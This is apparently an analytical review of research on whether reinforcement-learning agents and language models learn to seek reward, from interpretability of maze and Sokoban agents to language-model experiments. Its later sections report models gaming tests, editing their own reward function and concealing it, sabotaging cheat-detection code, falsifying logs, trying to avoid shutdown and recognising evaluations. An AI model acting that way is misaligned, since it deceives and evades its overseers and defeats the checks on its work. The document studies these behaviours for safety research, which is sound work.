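Suppose the activations h are (1, 2) and p is (3, 4), so the readout is 3 + 8 = 11. To raise it to 36, the formula adds p to h. The new activations are (4, 6), and the readout is 12 + 24 = 36.

A large edit may break the network, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that the agent uses the edited information. For that, the agent has to act as the edited information implies, and it should do so much less often after edits of a similar size in random directions.

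### The mouse's map of the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 region of the maze. The network has 3.5 million weights, and its only input at each step is an image of the maze.

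They ran the mouse in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region. In each maze, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square, so the mouse had to choose. Always predicting that it would choose the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes. A statistical model was right in 82.4%, using only the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese.

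Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. This fits an agent that tends to approach cheese when it sees cheese nearby. It doesn't fit an agent that maximises discounted return, because that agent's choice would depend on the number of steps to the cheese and not on the straight-line distance.

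The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. By looking at these maps, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from a different maze. This changed the mouse's preferred action at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the location of the cheese, though they must also carry something else that affects its choice.

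When the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and the edit worked less well the further the target was from the mouse's usual path to the top right. They measured the edit's success as the average probability (a geometric mean) that the mouse gave to each step of the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. Real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

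They also computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. The network doesn't seem to have a single variable for each goal that researchers can raise or lower to make the mouse pursue that goal more or less.

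Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as goal representations, but the channels could equally be part of the mouse's perception. Any agent that can walk to cheese has to register where it is, and subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. An agent that wanted reward and believed that cheese brought it would also follow a false cheese signal. The edits show that the mouse's actions depend on where its network locates the cheese, but not why the mouse goes there.

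### Sokoban agents that plan without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gets 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step.

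In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a general network for such games. It had a memory but no built-in planner, and it ran its layers several times before each move. They trained it with a standard model-free method, and its behaviour suggested planning. For example, it solved more levels if it had time to process the board before its first move.

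Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network revised them when they turned out to be blocked.

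To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations on the short route to mean "never" and those at the start of the long route to mean "this way". When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Without edits, the agent takes the short route, so the edited plan determined its moves even though this reduced its reward.

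Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on hard levels from the standard collection. The prediction score in the table is an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The last column shows how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
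| Direction of the agent's own steps | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the activations it uses hardly affects the agent. Someone who had only trained probes might have concluded that the agent first chooses a box and then acts on that choice. Edits to box pushes often failed because the new push would have got the box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for box pushes rose to 82.5%.

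Turner restricts his argument to model-free methods. These findings complicate that restriction, because a network trained with such a method can evidently learn to predict some results of its actions internally. It could in principle use that ability to plan for reward, but the plans in these agents are about boxes, squares and moves.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the planning happens. They could read the plans from single channels without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of planned routes. Wiping what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network's weights extend a route by copying its activation to the next square. A wall produces negative activation, which spreads back along the route and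 erases the dead end. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a search through possible moves with a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran the network without the search, so it chose each move in a single pass. The network isn't a pure case of reinforcement learning, because Leela's developers trained this version by supervised learning to match the results of searches guided by an earlier model. Wins and losses therefore shaped its choice of moves only indirectly.

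Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They altered one detail of each position, such as adding a pawn, in a way that strongly affected the network's preferred move. Then they ran the network on the original position while copying in activations from the altered one, one square at a time. Copying in the middle-layer activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the right first move by as much, on average, as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most important other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

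A probe also predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers alternative sequences of moves, though how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

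### Looking for reward

None of these studies found a representation of reward in the network apart from the critic's estimate of return. This is weak evidence that there isn't one, because most of them didn't test for one. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested for something close by training a probe to predict the critic's estimate from the Sokoban agent's memory. The probe explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the estimate. They think it indirectly counts the squares that the agent is going to step on, which almost determines the remaining return. They also looked for a separate value for each plan the agent might be considering, and couldn't find one. Their reported causal tests covered boxes, targets and steps, so they don't show whether the agent's moves depend on the critic's estimate.

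The nearest thing to a learned objective is in the 2025 study, where Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations along a route work somewhat like a value function. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the route with the strongest activations. If so, what the agent values differs from its training reward. Training deducts 0.1 from the reward for each step, but a route's strength does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because it connects a box to its target sooner.

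To test this, they inserted two unfinished routes into the agent's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and both were two squares short of completion. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter. On ordinary levels, preferring whichever plan is completed first earns about as much reward as preferring short plans, so training would have done little to correct it.

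At the start of some levels, the agent also walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points with every step. The 2024 study shows that this gives the network more time to complete its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo. When the researchers gave the agent six steps of thinking time without a penalty, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Losing a few tenths of a point is worthwhile if it improves the chance of earning 10 for finishing the level. A probe for whether the agent was currently circling did poorly, so the network may not represent what it is doing. Training can apparently produce an agent that sensibly gives up a little reward for a better chance of a larger one, without giving it any concept of that trade.

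These agents never observe the process that rewards them, which limits what can be concluded from them. The mouse receives an image of its maze, and the Sokoban agent receives the board and its own earlier activations. Neither receives its score or can see the code that computes it. In both games the reward depends entirely on visible events, such as a box landing on a target, so a separate representation of reward would not have helped the agent. The lack of a reward representation in a maze agent is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can watch its score, or about a language model that has read about graders. But the Sokoban agents are evidence against the idea that training on reward must produce a representation of reward in any agent that can plan.

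Better evidence would come from an agent that receives its reward as an input and has to keep track of it. Branwen's imagined network with a memory, which switches arms when the reward moves, is one example. Researchers could look for a record of recent rewards in the agent's activations and edit it. If the agent then switched arms although its real rewards had not changed, it would be using a representation of reward.

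### When the network plays a different move

Showing that a mechanism affects a network's output doesn't prove that it determines the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would output if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles lead to checkmate.

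The look-ahead was working in these positions. The same squares mattered as in the puzzles the network solves, and probes could still decode the player's second move, though less accurately. But most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and the network's late layers increasingly favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to give less weight to countering the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

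The training objective wasn't at fault. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these positions, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move on average. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value head, which estimates the chance of winning, also rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Similarly, the CoinRun actor ran past the place its critic valued most. With enough search, the full program finds the right moves, so it behaves more like an agent that maximises its chance of winning than the policy network does alone.

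Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all these positions. Knowing about a mechanism can still lead to good predictions when the mechanism controls the output. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend the Sokoban agent's plans, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level even though it had trained on 10 by 10 levels.

It is much harder to show that a network does not contain something. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and 21 of the Sokoban agent's 96 channels still have no interpretation. Even in the mouse's small network, trained on a game that is easy to follow, real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than edits to every cheese channel the researchers had found.

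## Training experiments with language models

A maze agent starts training with random weights, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning after being pretrained to predict an enormous amount of text. It can already solve equations and write programs, and its pretraining text includes material about graders, people who cheat on tests and AIs that go wrong. Reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's existing behaviours more frequent. As with the lever, training can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples.

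This makes it harder to tell what the reward contributed. If a model gets better at mathematics during training, it may have learned something new from the rewards, or training may have brought out a skill it already had. If a model learns to cheat on tests and then rewrites its own scoring code, it may be pursuing reward, or it may have started to act like the cheating AIs described in its training data.

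### Coin tosses that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The researchers then trained separate copies with different rewards, some of them useless by design:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
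|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The same, but only on questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, every policy earns 0.5 on average. No policy maximises reward better than another, so reward maximisation gives no reason to expect one result over another, yet the model still changed in a definite way.

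Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this switch would have raised the score to just under 60%, accounting for about half of the actual gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points.

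The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewards given at random or for wrong answers also did little for the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, although only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the rest. Its score fell when the researchers rewarded it for boxed answers, but rose by 8.9 points when they rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python. The effect of such a reward evidently depends on how the model already tends to answer.

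### Clipping, leaked tests and dormant skills

Rewards assigned by coin toss should not, on average, move a model in any particular direction. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean of its group, so any answer is as likely to gain probability as to lose it. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because then most of the penalised answers are correct too.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses. Clipping stops rewards from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by more than 20% on one batch of answers, and stops penalties from lowering it further once it has fallen by more than 20%. Updates in the opposite direction still apply. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and their effects roughly cancel. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives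 the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, whose upper limit is 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit ever applies. On balance, random updates therefore make the tokens that the model already strongly favours even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and runs got better or worse by chance. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that the same model's accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation, which shows little because random pushes tend to cancel over many updates while a small bias adds up.

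Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. They argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of a model's 16 answers to a question are correct, correct rewards push towards those answers with a total weight of n(16 − n)/16, and random rewards lose all of this on average. The loss is 4 for a model with 8 correct answers and 1.75 for a model with 14. But the formula also gives a loss of 1.75 for a model with 2 correct answers, and a small loss does not by itself explain why the score rose.

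Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorised test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and in 54.6% of cases it completed the problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8% of cases. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figure was zero, so the older problems had almost certainly leaked into its training text. The researchers then generated fresh arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards raised its performance steadily, random rewards brought marginal and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of Qwen's layers, also traces the gains to memorised answers.

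Part of the improvement may have come from the model getting used to the question format rather than getting better at mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat template around each question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise researchers more generally for crediting reinforcement learning with better reasoning when the trained model doesn't beat the original model given a better prompt.

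Leaked tests can't explain all the gains from random rewards, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They took two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on a more selective mix of text. Both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so any difference in their gains must come from the models. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one 13.7.

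In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, the score never exceeded 23%. The 68.5% should be treated with some caution, because picking the best run by its accuracy uses information about the right answers that the rewards did not contain. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use.

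*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Under any of these explanations, rewarding answers by coin toss did not teach the model mathematics. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Under correct rewards, the share of answers with code also rose at first, but it later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. A rising test score therefore isn't enough to show that a model learned what its reward specified. Researchers also need to test the model on new problems and compare it with a copy trained on random rewards.

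### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that a model cheated more after they trained it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks with a few visible tests, at least one of which was wrong. A program could pass a wrong test only by treating its input as a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated in 28% of its answers.

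The researchers then sampled ten answers per task, kept only honest ones, and checked these with another language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They removed the instruction to pass the tests from these examples and fine-tuned the model on them. On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before fine-tuning, while another copy trained with the instruction left in cheated less often.

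The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The programs were honest, but the model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered adding a special case for the wrong tests, then decided to write the correct program first. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on new tasks this sometimes led to cheating.

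The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only the model that wrote the examples could pick up. They made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, but those models had cheated a lot to begin with, and training with the instruction left in reduced their cheating further.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, counts it as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. One commenter pointed out that this conflates two claims. The model trained on text that included the reasoning, so it is not surprising that similar reasoning became more common. The experiment doesn't test whether training also strengthens the hidden computations behind an output. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help test this, and Azarbal agreed that it would be worth doing.

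The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so no reward was involved. Azarbal and colleagues think this is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. But the experiment shows that a perfect grader of final answers wouldn't be enough to predict what a model learns, since every example would have passed.

### Text gridworlds without a stated goal

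In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao had language models play small text versions of games that DeepMind had designed for safety research. Some of these games have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the model the grid and the available moves but did not state a goal or describe the rewards.

In one game, a supervisor who is only sometimes present punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but a reward maximiser would have taken the long way round when the supervisor was present. The results are better explained by the models heading straight for the goal, which doesn't require them to pursue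 reward.

The high safety scores were also misleading. In a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked straight onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on four of the games with GRPO. One was a boat race in which the boat earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to go back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 points of visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50 on both. The reward explains why the models learned to cross arrows instead of wandering about. Explaining why they didn't improve beyond 22 points also requires knowing that they never sampled a full lap.

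Prompting the models to explore, adding a bonus for randomness and assigning credit more precisely to each step did not solve the problem. In another game, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ended the episode and stopped the penalty of 1 point per step. Only the largest model learned to reach the goal reliably, and only in one run. In a game with lava, training worked well, and the models also did well when the layout changed.

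### From flattery to the reward function

A model that has learned to game one reward might go on to tamper with another. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested this by giving a model increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. At first, the model earned reward for agreeing with the user's political views. Later, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. In the last environment, used only for testing, the model had access to a copy of its own training code and could edit the function that computed its reward.

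The model edited that function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these, it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the function in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the training on milder cheating must have made the difference.

Turner cites the same experiment as evidence that models rarely tamper with their reward, but gives the count as 8 in 33,000. The correct count is more than five times as high, though still very low. The training caused some tampering but did not produce a reward optimiser. An agent that reliably preferred reward to the task would have edited the function in most trials, especially since the researchers had told the model it was in training and had given it a private scratchpad for planning.

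Even the 45 cases don't show that reward was the model's goal. The model had already been rewarded for altering a checklist that recorded its failures, so it could have learned a more general habit of changing any file that prevents a good result. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. Additional training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

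### Cheating in training and misbehaviour elsewhere

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models. They first taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat in them, either through invented documents or in the prompt. One way was to end the program before any test could fail, with a signal that all the tests had passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat.

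The model also began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful plans and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

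None of this sabotage would have earned reward in the coding environments, so the reward explains the cheating much better than it explains the sabotage. The experiment is more realistic than Anthropic's earlier one because the environments were real. But the researchers chose environments they knew to be vulnerable and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

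In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then tended to choose graders who knew less about the subject, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them the maximum. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. Unlike the preference for ignorant graders, the fantasies about dictatorship do not look like an interest in reward.

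Models can learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. In Countdown-Code, an environment described by Wang (2026), a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to cheat from fine-tuning data in which only a small fraction of examples contained cheating. If a model cheats after reinforcement learning, researchers therefore need to check whether it already did so before. Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

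*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes models that were not told to cheat but were trained by reinforcement learning on four games with built-in loopholes. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models that graded their own answers learned to claim the answers were correct whether or not they were, because audits were rare. Models that wrote summaries learned to produce text that scored well on word overlap. Others learned to refuse harmful requests only when the writing style resembled a safety test.

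In the fourth game, models submitted their code in a file that also contained a score field, and they learned to change the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore produced reward tampering. But training rewarded the edit directly, as it rewarded the trash robot for bumping the button. A habit of writing a high number in that field would explain the behaviour without any general interest in reward, so the result doesn't refute Turner's prediction.

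IBM Research describes these exploits as general skills that carry over to new tasks, but the paper's abstract calls the transfer "structured but limited". In several cases, exploits that models learned by reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those they learned by imitating another model.

### The same reward with a different instruction

MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed one line of the prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these environments, or even to ask it to cheat. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases and received the same rewards for it, but its misbehaviour outside the coding tasks fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

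This is probably because a model that already follows instructions needs little change to cheat when asked, so training can reward cheating without making the model more inclined to cheat unasked. If the instructions don't permit cheating, the model has to become an assistant that cheats against them.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which tends to make them malicious in general. If the training prompt described the model as a "malicious, evil assistant", the model was rarely malicious afterwards under an ordinary prompt. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back. The prompt "You write insecure code" also did so to some extent, and even a prompt about writing secure code had some effect. Inoculation seems to tie the bad behaviour to certain cues, and related cues can still trigger it.

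Azarbal later helped develop a similar method called recontextualisation. The model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them with a prompt that is more tolerant of it. The experiment with honest programs did the opposite, producing answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating and removing that prompt for training. In both cases, what the model learns depends on the difference between the prompt that produced the answers and the one used in training.

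These results suggest that a model's motives are difficult to predict from its reward function. In the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the reward, the tasks and the final rate of cheating were almost the same with and without permission to cheat, yet the models behaved very differently in other settings.

### A model trained to please its graders

Researchers can deliberately train a model to seek reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers. Afterwards, it also exploited the other five, although it had been trained only on descriptions of them.

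If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, it wouldn't have shown the other five behaviours. It must have connected what it had read about reward models with what it did in its answers, and learned something like "do what reward models prefer". This is close to the definition of reward-seeking used by Højmark and colleagues. An outside observer who knew the supposed biases could have predicted the model's odd recipes.

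The researchers worked hard to produce this result, supplying the beliefs about reward models and rewarding the model for acting on them. The experiment shows that a language model can have such a goal and apply it to new cases, but not that ordinary training would produce one. As a simpler method, Turner suggests telling a model to complete tasks in order to maximise its reward, then training it on the resulting answers, perhaps with the instruction removed.

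### Wanting reward or playing the villain

There are two main ways to interpret the spread of cheating. One is that training teaches the model to work out what its grader rewards and to pursue it. The other is that the model learns from its own cheating that it is an AI that cheats, and then behaves as it expects such an AI to behave.

An interest in reward explains why flattery might lead to reward tampering, and why the models trained by Taylor and colleagues preferred graders who knew little. It doesn't explain dictator fantasies, helping malicious strangers, or sabotage that no grader rewarded. A bad self-image explains all of these, and can explain the tampering too, since cheating AIs in stories often tamper with their rewards. It therefore accounts better for the wider misbehaviour, but it is also more flexible, because almost anything bad a model does will fit some story about a bad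 AI.

The effect of inoculation prompting fits well with the idea that models learn a self-image, since cheating with permission is weak evidence about character. Learned reward-seeking could also explain it. If the prompt asks for cheating, a model can earn full reward by following instructions, so training need not strengthen its tendency to seek a high score from the grader. The experiments therefore show that the instruction matters as well as the reward, but not whether it prevents a change in self-image or learned reward-seeking.

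The readings are also compatible, since a model could act out Turner's stereotype of the reward-seeking AI. For a developer, that model would be a reward-seeker wherever its motive came from, but the origin would matter for prevention, because changing the stories in the training text might help.

The models' written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of whether they want reward either. Turner points out that "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, a phrase copied from text about AI, a step towards some other goal, or an expression of a real wish for reward.

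Most of these experiments are good at showing what one part of training causes, because they compare copies of a model that differ only in that part. They can't show whether a model cheats because it wants reward or because it sees itself as a cheat, since its belief about the grader hardly ever varies independently of its history of cheating. One could test this by convincing a model that has learned to cheat that its grader now detects and penalises cheating. If it wanted reward, it should stop, whereas a model that simply saw itself as a cheat might carry on. Højmark and colleagues varied beliefs about the grader in this way, including in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

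## Do language models follow what they think the grader rewards?

A model that seeks reward must act on some belief about what earns it. The easiest place to look for such beliefs is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On some tests late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, more than half of this reasoning mentioned graders or oversight.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of its task. In a test called Log Falsification, for example, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit, and it speculates about which keywords the scoring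 program will look for.

Metagaming became more common during this training, both on engineering tests and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One narrower kind, where the model says it is probably in an alignment evaluation, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations and stayed at zero on the engineering tests. The training included no alignment environments. In Log Falsification, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

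Incentives affected how much the model talked about being evaluated. In another test, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. Such talk increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment.

Some of the reasoning looks like plain reward-seeking. In one test, the model answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned about how to "maximize final reward" and wrote that it cared only about its grade for the conversation. But it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and elsewhere it called the same test both an evaluation and a training environment. It also began to write about "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for many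 things related to deception or evaluation.

The model's actions did not follow this talk closely. In the survey test, it reasoned more and more about oversight, yet it falsified its answers about as often at the end as at the start. A model can work out what a grader wants and ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. When Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of these actions came without written reasoning about graders.

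Safety training makes the text even harder to interpret. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write about graders, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. Later models may be better at keeping such thoughts out of their text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning.

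The o3 results bear on the idea that models misbehave because they have come to see themselves as cheats. Successful cheating stayed very rare in this part of o3's training, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model adopting a villainous persona. o3 still reasoned about its graders, so this reasoning doesn't require a history of cheating.

### An even number or a reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion post, describes a much simpler test. The model is told to give an even number, but a field attached to the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn reward. The researchers counted an odd answer as gaming. The rate of gaming varied greatly with the wording of the instruction, but the late checkpoint consistently gamed more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

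The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model was following any conspicuous hint, on the assumption that it must be there for a reason. The model exploited the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", and did so more as training went on, but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". It was therefore responding to the field's meaning, not just its presence. By the end of capabilities training, it would even follow a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

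Forbidding the behaviour did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint still sometimes gave an odd number when told that this would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. It also did so when told that a check was almost certain, or that a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In one such case, its reasoning was that the warning was a bluff, because the data set was too large for anyone to review by hand.

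The lower rate in the released o3 probably reflects its safety training, but this doesn't show that the model no longer aims for reward. One of the researchers thinks it likely that the released model often doesn't follow the hint because it recognises an alignment test, but they have not tested this.

It is also unclear how the model interprets the hint. It may treat the field as part of the task, and it sometimes reasons that developers want to see whether it is cunning enough. A more capable model may suspect a trap. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 interpreted a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. If it did this because it expected a real grader to approve, it was seeking reward by ignoring the stated grader. Any test that describes the grader in the prompt has this problem.

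### Two copies with opposite beliefs

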